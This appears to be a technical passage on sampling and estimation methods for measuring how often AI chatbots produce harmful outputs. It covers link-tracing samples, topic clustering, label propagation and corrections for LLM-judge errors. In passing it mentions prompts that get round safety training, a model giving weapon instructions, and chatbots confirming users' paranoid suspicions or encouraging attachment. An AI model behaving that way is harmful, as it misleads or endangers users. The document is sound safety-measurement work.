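| 10 | 182 | 1,818 | 649 |

Sampling two conversations per user is slightly better than sampling one, and sampling ten is much worse. If the users' situations don't take long to understand, drawing conversations individually is best. A simple random sample of conversations has no design effect to correct, no matter how concentrated harm is among a few users.

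### When there is no list to sample from

Some populations have no sampling frame. For example, nobody has a list of the people in a city who inject drugs, so researchers can't draw a random sample to estimate how common HIV is among them. They can instead use snowball sampling, starting with a few people they know of, asking them to bring in others, and repeating. *Novel Sampling Design for Respondent-driven Sampling* (2016) describes respondent-driven sampling, which the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced in 1997, as a variant of snowball sampling.

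The researchers recruit a few "seeds", pay them to take part and give each a few coupons, usually three, to pass on to friends. Friends who turn up with a coupon get coupons of their own, and so on until the sample is large enough. People with many contacts are more likely to receive a coupon, so the estimate gives them less weight:

Σ (y_i/d_i) / Σ (1/d_i),

where d_i is the number of contacts that person i has in the population. This is the ratio estimator again, with the number of contacts in place of the inclusion probability.

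Goel and Salganik (2010), in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, tested the method on 85 real social networks, one of people at high risk of HIV in Colorado Springs and 84 of pupils in American schools. They knew every person's traits, so they could compare each estimate with the true value. They simulated 10,000 samples of 500 people from each network under ideal conditions, in which everyone invited took part and people chose among their contacts at random. The estimates had almost no bias but varied widely between samples. The median design effect was 11.0 in Colorado Springs and 5.9 in the schools, so a sample of 500 was about as precise as a simple random sample of 45 people in Colorado Springs or 85 in the schools. The usual 95% intervals typically contained the true value only 52% of the time in Colorado Springs and 62% in the schools.

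Researchers planning real studies had all assumed a design effect below 2.5. Other simulations have since found typical design effects of 1 to 3 and coverage of about 93%. The results depend on details such as whether a person can enter the sample twice.

The variance comes from chains of referrals that stay in one community for a long time, which can happen if people mostly know others like themselves. Let r be the average number of people each participant recruits, and let λ₂ measure how slowly referrals stop depending on the community they started in, from 0 for immediately to 1 for never. Rohe (2015), in *Network driven sampling; a critical threshold for design effects*, showed that as the sample grows, the design effect levels off if r is below 1/λ₂² but keeps growing if r is above it.

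For two communities of equal size, λ₂ is 1 − 2c, where c is the share of referrals that cross from one to the other. With two recruits per participant, the threshold is at c of about 15%. If only 5% of referrals cross, quadrupling the sample lowers the standard error by 19%, compared with 50% for independent draws.

Rocha, Thorson and colleagues (2015), in *Respondent-driven sampling bias induced by clustering and community structure in social networks*, simulated samples of up to 500 from artificial networks of 10,000 people. A quarter of the people had a trait that was concentrated in the smallest communities. With strong communities, respondent-driven sampling underestimated the trait, and individual estimates were off by at least 45% of the true value on average, even when everyone invited took part. With weak communities, the average error was at least 15%. The design effect reached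 40. When the trait was in the largest communities instead, the method overestimated it. Choosing seeds from only one kind of community made the errors worse.

The holder of a log already has a sampling frame, so they have no reason to accept the limitations of link-tracing to estimate a rate. Starting from user reports and following links to other conversations would be snowball sampling, without the coupons that respondent-driven sampling uses to track and limit recruitment.

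People outside the companies may have no such choice. A researcher who wants to compare companion chatbots from a dozen providers has no list of their users, and nobody keeps a central log of what people do with models on their own computers. The researcher could ask participants to donate transcripts and to recruit friends who use similar apps. The weights would depend on how many such friends participants say they have. *A review of reported network degree and recruitment characteristics* (Avery, Macpherson and colleagues, 2021) found that these reports are imprecise for people with more than about 15 contacts. Users who swap prompts in closed online groups would also form tight communities, the kind in which the method does worst.

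## Whether topics or network links can replace labels

A company that holds a log can work out the topic of every conversation, and link conversations that share a user or a prompt, without anyone reading them. Labels are scarce, so an estimate that needs no new ones would be useful. Such an estimate would assume that harm concentrates in certain topics or communities of users, that a program can find these groups without labels, and that the auditor already knows the rate of harm in each group or can use an old figure because the rate changes slowly. If these assumptions held, the auditor would only have to count the conversations in each group, multiply each count by the group's rate, and add up the results.

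Harm concentrates by topic, though less than one might hope. The other two assumptions can fail without any sign in the group sizes.

### How much harm concentrates by topic

Sharma and colleagues broke down their Claude.ai results by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, which includes distorting the user's beliefs or making moral judgements or personal decisions for them. The rate was about 5% for society and culture and for healthcare and wellness, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A model had to label individual conversations to produce these rates, so they can't replace labelling.

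Suppose that an invented log has three groups with rates in this range. (This harm is much commoner than the one in the main example, at 2% of all conversations.)

| Group | Share of the log | Rate of harm | Share of the harm | Reads under Neyman allocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 40% | 0.5% | 10% | 450 |
| Other subjects | 50% | 2% | 50% | 1,117 |
| Relationships | 10% | 8% | 40% | 433 |

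A conversation about relationships is 16 times as likely to be harmful as one about software, but the best allocation of 2,000 reads across topics lowers the standard error only from 0.313 to 0.280 percentage points. This reduces the variance by a factor of 1.25, compared with about 3 for the classifier's flags in the main example.

A short formula explains the difference. Let W_h be a group's share of the log and s_h its share of the harmful conversations. If the harm is rare, the standard deviation of the labels in the group is close to the square root of its rate, which is p × s_h/W_h. Putting this into the formula for the best allocation shows that the variance falls by a factor of about

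1/(Σ √(W_h × s_h))².

For the three groups, the sum is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9, so the factor is about 1.23. The exact figure is slightly higher because a harm with a rate of 8% isn't very rare. This approximation doesn't depend on the overall rate, so using these topics would help about as little if the harm were twenty times rarer. The gain depends on how far each group's share of the harm differs from its share of the log. "Other subjects" makes up half of the log and contains half of the harm, so singling it out achieves nothing. The flagged conversations, by contrast, make up 2% of the log and contain 80% of the harm.

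In *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, stratification cut the variance by about 20% in both applications. Optimal allocation did little better than proportional allocation, because it was hard to form strata that differed much in how well a model predicted the human scores.

### Finding the groups without labels

Narrower topics might separate harmful conversations from harmless ones better than broad subjects do. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic uses to find such topics. A language model first writes a short answer to a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Another model turns each answer into an embedding. The k-means algorithm then picks a set number of centres, and repeatedly assigns each embedding to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its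 members. Finally, a language model writes a title and summary for each cluster from a sample of its conversations, and arranges the clusters under broader headings.

Clio groups conversations by topic cheaply and accurately. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

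A topic describes what the user asked for, but whether an output is harmful depends on what the model answered. Suppose two users each tell the model that their colleagues are spying on them, and the model confirms one user's suspicion but gently questions the other's. Both conversations will probably end up in the same cluster because they have the same topic, although only one contains the harm. A cluster of chemistry conversations can likewise contain a thousand about homework and one in which the model gives instructions for making a weapon.

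Even clusters with alarming titles contain a mix of harmful and harmless conversations. Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the classifiers missed some violations there, but the titles can't show how many.

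The researchers also had a language model rate each conversation's "concern" from 1 to 5. Across clusters, the average rating had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of conversations that the classifiers flagged, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. But both are machine labels, and the comparison treated the concern ratings as the truth. An auditor who identifies risky clusters this way is still labelling conversations. Sharma and colleagues first had a model rate behaviour for severity, then clustered descriptions of it to learn what forms the harm took.

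Even if harm is concentrated in a few clusters, that is of little use until someone knows which ones. Suppose that a program divides the 1,000,000 conversations of the main example into 1,000 clusters of equal size, and that all 1,000 harmful conversations are in ten of them, where they make up 10% of the conversations. An auditor who knew which ten could read only from those and cut the variance about 110-fold. An auditor who doesn't know might use the whole budget to read two conversations from each cluster. This gives a 19% chance of finding a harmful conversation in each of the ten, so the auditor will identify about two of them.

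*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* estimated an image classifier's accuracy on many tasks and also found that grouping by content did worse than grouping by predicted outcomes. With proportional allocation, ten strata built from the predicted chance of a correct answer generally gave more precise estimates than ten clusters of image embeddings. The variance fell more than tenfold on some tasks and not at all on others. An image's content is only loosely related to whether the classifier gets it right, as is a conversation's topic to whether the model behaves well.

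Rare harms are especially hard to find by clustering. Tamkin and colleagues note that k-means can group unusual topics poorly, and that Clio only finds patterns that many conversations share. Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and it can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

### Old rates and current group sizes

Suppose the auditor nevertheless has sensible groups and a reliable old rate for each one. Multiplying the old rates by the current group sizes gives what survey statisticians call a synthetic estimate:

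Σ (current share of group h) × (old rate in group h).

*Frontiers in Small Area Estimation Research* (Molina, 2024), a review for the World Bank, traces the term "synthetic estimator" to a 1973 definition. A synthetic estimator applies a reliable figure for a large area to the small areas inside it, on the assumption that they have the same characteristics. Statisticians used a related method in 1945 to estimate how many radio stations families heard in each of 500 American counties. They had a mail survey of all 500, with a response rate of only 20%, and a thorough survey of 85. They used the 85 counties to work out how the two surveys were related, then predicted the thorough survey's result for the other 415. Their estimates relied on data from other places at about the same time. An auditor who uses old rates relies instead on earlier data from the same source, collected when the company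 may have been running a different model.

The table shows how the estimate performs for the three invented groups.

| What changes | True prevalence | Synthetic estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| Relationships grow from 10% to 15% of the log, and software shrinks to 35% | 2.38% | 2.38% |
| A model update doubles the 8% rate | 2.80% | 2.00% |
| The same update, while relationships shrink to 8% and software grows to 42% | 2.49% | 1.85% |

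The synthetic estimate tracks a change in the mix of traffic exactly, as long as the rates stay the same. It doesn't respond when the update makes the model worse, because the formula doesn't use the new model's outputs. In the last row, it falls even though harm increases. A developer therefore can't use this method to find out whether a release made the model more harmful.

The estimate can also look very precise. If the old rates came from a large study, their standard errors are small, and so is the standard error of the synthetic estimate. Molina calls the assumption of equal rates "hardly true" and says the resulting bias is typically large. The review treats about 10% as the largest relative bias a useful small-area estimate can have. After the update in the table, the relative bias is 29%.

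Some evidence suggests that the rates within subjects change over time. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The six riskiest subjects made up a growing share of those conversations, and the rates within those subjects also rose. A synthetic estimate would have caught the first change but missed the second. The researchers conclude that a shift between subjects can't explain the whole trend. OpenAI's finding that rates often vary more from week to week under one model than between models also suggests that old rates may not stay accurate, although it concerns whole deployments, not single topics.

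The groups also have to stay the same. If the auditor reruns k-means on this month's log, the new clusters won't match the old ones, so the auditor can't apply the old rates to them. Keeping the old centres avoids this, but then the auditor has to assign conversations about a new product feature to the nearest old cluster and use that cluster's rate.

### Spreading labels along links

Using links between conversations may avoid the need for rates from earlier logs. Reviewers label a few conversations from the current log, and a program infers the remaining labels from those of linked conversations. This relies on homophily, the tendency of linked items to have the same label.

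A common measure of homophily is the share of links that join two items with the same label. This measure can mislead when one label is rare. If a harm occurs in 0.1% of conversations and the links are random, 99.8% of them will join two conversations with the same label, because nearly every conversation is harmless. A figure of 99.8% would therefore not show whether harmful conversations tend to be linked to each other. A more informative measure is the share of a harmful conversation's neighbours that are also harmful.

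The standard method for inferring the missing labels is label propagation, also called Laplace learning. It fixes the value of each labelled conversation at 1 if harmful and 0 if harmless, then repeatedly sets every other conversation's value to the average of its neighbours' values until the values settle. An unlabelled conversation's final value is the probability that a random walk along the links, starting from that conversation, reaches a harmful labelled conversation before a harmless one.

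With very few labels, the walker wanders for so long that its starting point no longer matters. According to *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates* (2020), the values then become nearly constant across the network, with sharp spikes at the labelled items, so most items get the same class. The constant is the average of the known labels, weighted by each labelled item's number of links. With two classes, this means that items get the class whose labelled members have more links in total, as *Consistency of semi-supervised learning, stochastic tug-of-war games, and the p-Laplacian* (2024) explains.

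In the main example, reviewers can label one conversation in 500. If all conversations have about the same number of links and the network is well connected, a random sample of 2,000 with two harmful conversations gives every unlabelled conversation a value of about 0.1%. Averaging these values gives the same estimate as before propagation, with the same standard error. Propagation also doesn't correct for how the auditor chose which conversations to label. If the reviewers had instead read 2,000 flagged conversations, of which 4% are harmful, every value would be about 4% and the estimate would be forty times too high.

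The result is different if the log splits into small groups with no links between them, because the program can't spread labels from one group to another. In the link-following example, each group has 100 harmful conversations and 260 harmless neighbours. If one conversation in 500 is labelled, 49% of such groups contain no label, so the program has nothing to spread. Another 35% contain exactly one label, which the program applies to the whole group. If that label is "harmful", the program also marks the 260 harmless conversations as harmful.

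*Poisson Learning* (2020) traces nearly all of the collapse to a large constant bias in the values and introduces a method that classifies well with extremely few labels. The method fixes how labels spread, but it has no harmful label to spread if the reviewers found no harmful conversation, as happens in more than one in eight random samples of 2,000.

### Tests of inference from neighbours

In *Towards Quantifying Sampling Bias in Network Inference*, Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2018) tested how well a program can infer an item's label from its neighbours, and how much the results depend on which items are labelled at the start. They generated networks of 2,000 items in two equal classes and varied the share of links within a class from none to all. For each network, they compared ten ways of choosing the labelled items, using a classifier that learns from the sample how often each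 class links to the other.

When links were random, the classifier did no better than guessing, however many items were labelled and however they were chosen. When most links joined opposite classes, labels for a random 5% of the items were enough. When 90% of links joined the same class, labelling a random 5% gave a score of only about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though one would expect neighbours to help most in these networks. Sparse networks needed 10% if the labels came from randomly chosen links, and dense ones needed 20% of items labelled at random. In a log of a million conversations, even 5% would be 50,000 labels.

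Labelling the 5% of items with the most links worked well in every network that had a pattern to learn. This method requires the whole network, which the holder of a log may well have. But the best-connected conversations aren't a random sample, so the auditor couldn't use their labels to estimate prevalence directly.

All these networks had classes of equal size. The study's one real network, a Facebook network of 701 people at Caltech, suggests that when classes are unequal, the classifier can miss most of the smaller one. The task was to infer gender, and the smaller group made up a third of the people. Even with 30% of people labelled at random, the classifier was wrong about 85% of the smaller group and 16% of the larger one. Counting its inferred labels would put the smaller group at about 16% of the unlabelled people instead of 33%. This was a hard case because homophily was weak (60%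 of links joined people of the same gender, compared with 56% expected from random links). But the classes would be far more unequal for a harm that occurs in one conversation in a thousand.

An auditor could first measure homophily and use links only if it is strong. *Dirichlet Meets Horvitz and Thompson* (Ajorlou, Mateos and Ruiz, 2025) shows how to estimate homophily from part of a network by applying the Horvitz–Thompson estimator to links instead of items. If every item enters the sample with probability p and the sample includes the links between chosen items, each link is included with probability p², because both of its ends must be sampled.

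Estimates from 30% of the items were very close to the true values in large networks. In an Amazon network with 334,863 items, the true share of links between items of the same type was 0.3804 and the average estimate was 0.3808. In a network of 251 web pages, the true share was 0.21 and the average estimate was 0.28. With 10% of the items, estimates of a related measure varied widely from sample to sample.

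An auditor who reads 2,000 of a million conversations samples 0.2% of them, so each link has only about a 1 in 250,000 chance of having both ends labelled. Even if every harmful conversation in the ten groups were linked to the other 99 in its group, that would make 49,500 links, and the sample would contain an average of 0.2 of them. For a rare harm, the auditor therefore can't tell from a random sample of this size whether harmful conversations link to one another. Reading the neighbours of the harmful conversations in the sample would be a better test.

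Even strong homophily wouldn't give the prevalence of harmful outputs. Thousands of people may copy a prompt for a cover letter, and a few hundred may copy one that gets round a model's safety training. The links group the conversations that share each prompt, but someone has to read at least one conversation to know which group is harmful. If a model update then stops the harmful prompt from working, people may keep pasting it for weeks, so the network looks the same even though the prompt no longer produces harmful outputs.

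Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) provide the best recent evidence for shared structure in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They gave two small models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, and collected five answers to each. Most prompts produced no failure in five tries. They then collected 150 new answers per prompt to see which of these apparently safe prompts had hidden failures. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 790 of 4,923 did (16%), and for Gemma 3n E4B, 214 of 5,610 did (3.8%).

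A program trained on the first five answers ranked the apparently safe prompts by their wording and embeddings. The researchers tested it only on kinds of request that were not in its training data. The table compares the number of hidden failures in the top tenth of each ranking with the number in a random tenth.

| Ranking | Qwen | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained program | 2.54 times | 1.87 times |
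| Average similarity to the five closest failing prompts | 2.40 times | 1.68 times |
| Share of failing prompts among the 20 nearest | 2.31 times | 1.82 times |

A prompt's neighbours therefore help predict whether it will fail, and looking at them directly works almost as well as training a model. But about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four fifths of Gemma's were outside the top tenth. An auditor who treated the top tenth and the rest as two strata, and divided the sample between them optimally, would reduce the variance of the estimated share of prompts with hidden failures by only about 7% for Qwen and 2% for Gemma.

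The first five answers gave nearly the same overall failure rate as 150 answers did. The rates were 7.50% and 7.54% for Qwen, and both were 0.63% for Gemma. The ranking helped find particular failures but wasn't needed to estimate how common failures were. Broadwater and Broadwater warn against treating failure rates among the selected prompts as rates for the whole set. They haven't tested the method on real traffic, and their machine judge agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 answers.

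### Using structure alongside labels

Topics and network links are much better suited to guiding the use of labels than to replacing them. Using topics as strata takes little effort and doesn't bias the estimate, and with a 1.25-fold gain, 2,000 reads are as informative as 2,500 would be without strata.

Grouping conversations can also reveal harms that don't show up in any single conversation. Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, so reviewers who correctly labelled a random sample would have counted no harm from this cluster. Staff investigated, found a coordinated operation and removed the accounts. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic also ran Clio after it released a model that could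 operate a computer, and again before the 2024 US elections, because it couldn't list in advance everything that might go wrong.

Topics are also useful for checking a sample's coverage. A topic with 1,000 conversations has about a 13.5% chance of being absent from a random sample of 2,000. If it is absent, the auditor can see this from the topic counts and read a few of its conversations. Tamkin and colleagues looked for clusters with high concern ratings but few flags from the safety classifiers, and found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In clusters with low ratings and many flags, they found false alarms about job applications, security-related programming and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. In the main example, the classifier misses 200 harmful conversations, and a comparison like this could suggest where to look for them.

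Auditors often want a rate for each topic, and here structure adds something that random sampling alone can't. With 2,000 reads spread over 20 topics, each topic gets only 100. Small-area estimation deals with this by combining a topic's own labels with what the other topics suggest. The best-known method is the Fay–Herriot model, which two statisticians introduced in 1979 to estimate incomes in very small American communities. Its estimate for a topic is

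γ × (the topic's own estimate) + (1 − γ) × (a prediction from all topics), with γ = σ²/(σ² + d).

Here d is the variance of the topic's own estimate, and σ² measures how much true rates differ from the prediction. The combined estimate stays close to the topic's own estimate when the topic has many labels, and moves towards the prediction when it has few. A synthetic estimate is the case where γ is zero.

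Suppose that the prediction is 2% for every topic, that true rates typically differ from it by one percentage point, and that 100 conversations are read from each topic. The standard error of a topic's own estimate is then about 1.4 points, and γ is about one third. A topic with six harmful conversations among the 100 gets an estimate of 3.4% instead of 6%, and a topic with none gets 1.3% instead of 0%. *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025) describes a popular related method, multilevel regression and poststratification, which predicts outcomes from many characteristics and then weights the groups by their true sizes.

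*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) tested such methods on two data sets in which every outcome was known. In the first, the researchers estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 types of task from about 27 labelled questions per type. The typical error was 8.2 percentage points when they estimated each type from its own labels alone. Moving the estimates towards a common average barely helped. The error fell to 5.9 points when they also used how often earlier models had answered each question correctly and how the task types were grouped into benchmarks.

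The second data set had 68,371 model responses that users had rated from 1 to 100. The researchers divided them into 63 groups by model and type of conversation, and sampled a tenth of the ratings. In the quarter of groups with the least precise estimates, smoothing the estimates with a language model's predictions and facts about each conversation cut the average width of the 95% intervals from 15 points to 7. The narrower intervals still contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

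Both tests involve common outcomes. When a harm is rare, a topic's sample may contain no harmful conversations, and the usual estimate of d is then zero. That makes γ equal to one, so the model leaves the topic's estimate at exactly 0%, even though data from other topics would help most here. The auditor has to calculate d from a pooled rate instead, as in the example above. Kawano and colleagues also note that the model's normal approximation is weakest in the smallest groups. The model can produce a figure for a topic with no labels, but they regard it as an open question when such figures are reliable.

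The labels in each group have to come from a random draw. Kawano and colleagues also simulated samples that were about twice as likely to include responses users had rejected. The bias persisted as the samples grew, while the intervals' coverage fell well below 95%.

A small random sample of labels from each group is often enough to reveal an outdated rate. In the three-group log, if the auditor reads 200 random conversations about relationships after the update that doubled the 8% rate, about 32 will be harmful. Replacing the old rate with the new one moves the estimate for the whole log from 2.0% to about 2.8%, and sampling in that group contributes a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points. Reading 110 conversations would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. The auditor also needs some labels in the other groups, since an update can change any of their rates.

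The increase becomes much harder to notice as the harm gets rarer. If every rate were a twentieth as high, the overall prevalence would be 0.1%, as in the main example, and the update would raise the rate in the relationships group from 0.4% to 0.8%. To have the same chance of noticing, the auditor would need about 2,500 random reads in that group alone, which is more than the whole budget.

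## Machine labels corrected by human ones

An LLM judge can read all million conversations in the log, so its count has no sampling error. The count does include the judge's mistakes, and when harm is rare, even a very accurate judge makes enough of them to change the estimate. The auditor can use human labels to measure and correct for these mistakes, but how much this helps depends mostly on which conversations the reviewers read.

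### False alarms and misses

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Its recall, r, is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. If the true prevalence is p, then

measured rate = r × p + f × (1 − p).

In an example from Dobi and colleagues, the prevalence is 0.1%. Counting the flags from a judge with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would give an estimate of 0.2%, nearly double the true rate. With a recall of 90%, the estimate would be 0.19%. The flags in the invented log have a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1.9%, so counting them gives 2%, twenty times the true rate.

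When harm is rare, a judge's misses distort the estimate much less than its false alarms do. A judge that misses 10% of the harm lowers the estimate by 10%, however rare the harm is. False alarms raise it by a fraction of about f/p, where f is the false positive rate and p is the true rate of harm, so the error grows without limit as harm gets rarer. For a judge with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, the two errors cancel when the true rate is about 1%, and below that the judge overestimates harm. False alarms also make changes look smaller. If the true rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, this judge's estimate rises from 0.19% to 0.28%, an increase of less than 50%.

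Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts to minimise false positives, as long as recall stays acceptable. When a sudden increase sets off an alert, the team labels the same items again and sends the positives that most affect the estimate to experts before accepting the increase as real.

### Solving for the true rate

If the auditor knows r and f, the formula above has only one unknown. The right-hand side equals f + (r − f) × p, so

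p = (measured rate − f)/(r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the judge in the example, it gives (0.19% − 0.1%)/(0.9 − 0.001), which is the true rate of 0.1%.

The weak point of this correction is the estimate of f, the judge's false positive rate. Suppose the auditor tests the judge on 500 harmless conversations and it flags none of them. By the rule of three, f could still be as high as 0.6%. A measured rate of 0.19% could therefore mean a prevalence of 0.21%, if f is zero, or a prevalence of zero, if f is 0.19% and all the flags are false alarms.

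Enlarging the test improves its precision slowly. To estimate a false positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, reviewers would have to read about 96,000 harmless conversations. Estimating a prevalence of 0.1% with the same margin from a simple random sample would take the same number of reads, because both tasks measure a rate of one in a thousand.

The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

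(variance of the measured rate + p² × variance of r + (1 − p)² × variance of f)/(r − f)².

The first term is zero if the judge has read the whole log, and the second is tiny because it is multiplied by p². Nearly all the error therefore comes from estimating f. If the auditor estimates f from human labels on 2,000 random log entries, the corrected prevalence has a standard error of about 0.079 percentage points, even with recall known exactly. Estimating prevalence directly from the same 2,000 labels, without the judge, gives a smaller standard error of 0.071 points.

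Pinterest normally publishes its uncorrected figure and checks the error rates separately. As a rule of thumb, it applies the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example, the false positive rate is more than half the measured rate.

### Agreement on hand-picked examples

The correction also needs error rates that apply to the log. Developers often measure them on a test set with plenty of harmful examples, because a random sample would contain almost none. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors for eight kinds of chatbot behaviour that might harm users psychologically, such as claiming to be conscious or encouraging emotional attachment. One person checked 2,959 machine labels on 644 responses, chosen to include enough positives and a spread of cases, and agreed with 92.4% of the labels. The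 researchers note that this figure applies to the targeted sample and does not measure the detectors' accuracy in the wider population.

If a judge with this accuracy made mistakes equally often on harmful and harmless conversations, it would flag about 76,000 harmless conversations in the invented log alongside 924 harmful ones. The real number of false alarms would probably be much lower, because most harmless conversations in a log are nothing like the difficult cases in a test set, but we can't tell how much lower from the 92.4%. Accuracy measured on the log itself would be no more useful, because a judge that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

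Error rates also change with the kind of conversation. Akpinar and colleagues combined a lightweight classifier with an LLM judge and had people check the flagged messages. In excerpts from conversations with delusional users, 97% of the flags were correct. In conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, about 76% were, though the sample was small. The judge on its own flagged 27% of Replika's replies for claiming to have a body. About three quarters of those replies contained role-play stage directions between asterisks, and the researchers couldn't say whether those should count.

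On 10,066 responses from WildChat, the judge flagged 0.4% for at least one of the eight behaviours and the two trained classifiers flagged 3.2% and 3.8%. Nobody labelled a random sample of these responses, so the true rate is unknown. (The paper gives 1.5% for the combined system, which is hard to square with the judge's 0.4%, since that system should flag a response only if the judge does too.)

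Dobi and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing the items for human checking with the same known probabilities as the main sample and weighting them the same way. This gives error rates for the traffic the company is measuring, but if the harm is rare, the sample will contain few positives from which to estimate recall.

### Correcting with a random sample

With human labels from a random sample, the auditor doesn't need separate estimates of recall and false positives. Let m_i be the machine label of conversation i and y_i its human label. The difference estimator is

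average of m_i over the whole log + average of (y_i − m_i) over the sample.

The first average is wrong by the judge's average error. The second estimates that error without bias, so the sum is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is. Survey statisticians have long used this estimator. It is also the basis of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 for combining a few human labels with many machine predictions.

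The corrected estimate is unbiased but can be imprecise. In the invented log, the classifier flags 2% of conversations. A random sample of 2,000 contains about 38 false alarms, so the correction subtracts about 1.9 percentage points and the estimate is about 0.1%. But the number of false alarms varies by about six from one sample to the next, and each one moves the estimate by 0.05 points. The standard error is 0.31 points, so about a third of auditors would get a negative prevalence. The variance is 19 times what it would be if they had used only the human labels.

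The tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the machine labels by a number λ:

λ × (average of m_i over the log) + average of (y_i − λm_i) over the sample.

This is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. Setting λ to 0 ignores the machine and setting it to 1 gives the plain difference estimator. The variance is smallest when λ is the covariance of the human and machine labels divided by the variance of the machine labels, and it is then 1 − ρ² times the variance without the machine, where ρ is the correlation between the two labels. For the classifier, the best λ is 0.04 and ρ² is 0.03, so tuning turns a disaster into a saving of 3%. (If the auditor estimates λ from the same sample, the result is identical to post-stratifying by the flags, and most of the 3% disappears.)

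A better judge helps more. One with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 1,899 conversations, of which 900 are harmful. The best λ is then 0.47 and the saving is 43%, although estimating λ from the roughly four flagged conversations in the sample would reduce the saving. The auditor could instead treat this judge's flags as strata and use Neyman allocation, reading 173 flagged conversations and 1,827 unflagged ones. That cuts the variance about eightfold.

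The table shows the variance of each method as a multiple of the variance of a simple random sample with the same 2,000 human reads.

| Machine labels | Random reads, untuned | Random reads, tuned | Used as strata |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier (80% recall, 1.9% false positives) | 19 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Judge (90% recall, 0.1% false positives) | 1.10 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

For rare harms, choosing which conversations to read therefore matters more than choosing how to correct the machine labels, because a correction can't add harmful conversations to a sample that has only two. Stratifying with the good judge gives reviewers about 82 harmful conversations for the same effort. As with the classifier, the upper bound on missed harm is still loose. If reviewers find no harm in the unflagged conversations they read, the bound is about 1,640 conversations, although this judge misses only 100.

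Reading and correcting also combine. With the inclusion probabilities π_i from importance sampling, the general form is

(1/N) × (Σ m_i over the log + Σ (y_i − m_i)/π_i over the sample).

Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies this kind of correction to machine-predicted labels. It works with any known chances of choosing each conversation for human labelling. The predictions can come from a model trained on the human labels, but then the prediction for each labelled conversation must come from a version of the model that wasn't trained on that conversation's label. Otherwise the model could memorise the labels, which would make every difference between the human and predicted labels zero and remove the correction.

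In active inference, a conversation's chance of being read grows with the machine's uncertainty about it. Mixing in equal-chance draws adds little variance here too. In the invented log with the good judge, making half of the draws equal-chance raises the variance by only about 4%.

### Errors that follow the conversation

A judge may make more mistakes in some kinds of conversation than in others, which matters whenever the auditor compares groups. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had rated for toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no "you" or similar word, and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%.

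Comments deeper in a reply thread more often address someone with a word such as "you". Among the non-toxic comments, 23% of those that start a thread contain such a word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. As a result, toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply under Haiku's labels, but falls by 0.12 points under the human labels. When Yue replaced "you" with "they" and relabelled a 5% sample, two thirds of the false trend disappeared. Telling the model that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself made the trend steeper, and so did letting it reason at length before answering.

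Yue proved that a judge with the same error rates in every group shrinks any difference between groups to r − f times its true size. The judge can create a difference or reverse its direction only if its error rates differ between the groups.

For an auditor, the two groups could be an old model and a new one. Suppose the true rate stays at 0.1%, but the judge mistakes some of the new model's warmer writing for harm, so the judge's false positive rate rises from 0.10% to 0.15%. The measured rate then rises from 0.19% to 0.24%. The Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates exaggerates this difference. It turns 0.24% into a prevalence of 0.156%, an apparent increase of 56% even though the true rate hasn't changed. The correction divides by r − f, which is less than one, so it enlarges any error that it doesn't remove. In Yue's data, the same kind of correction raised Haiku's false trend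 from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

High overall agreement with human labellers does little to prevent a machine judge from distorting a trend. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two labellers agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Yue showed that a judge with a kappa of 0.9, flagging as many of the news comments as people do, could produce any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level, depending on which few comments it mislabelled. Labellers in the study with higher agreement usually distorted the trend less. But among seven language models set to flag as many comments as people did, the two that agreed best with people distorted it most.

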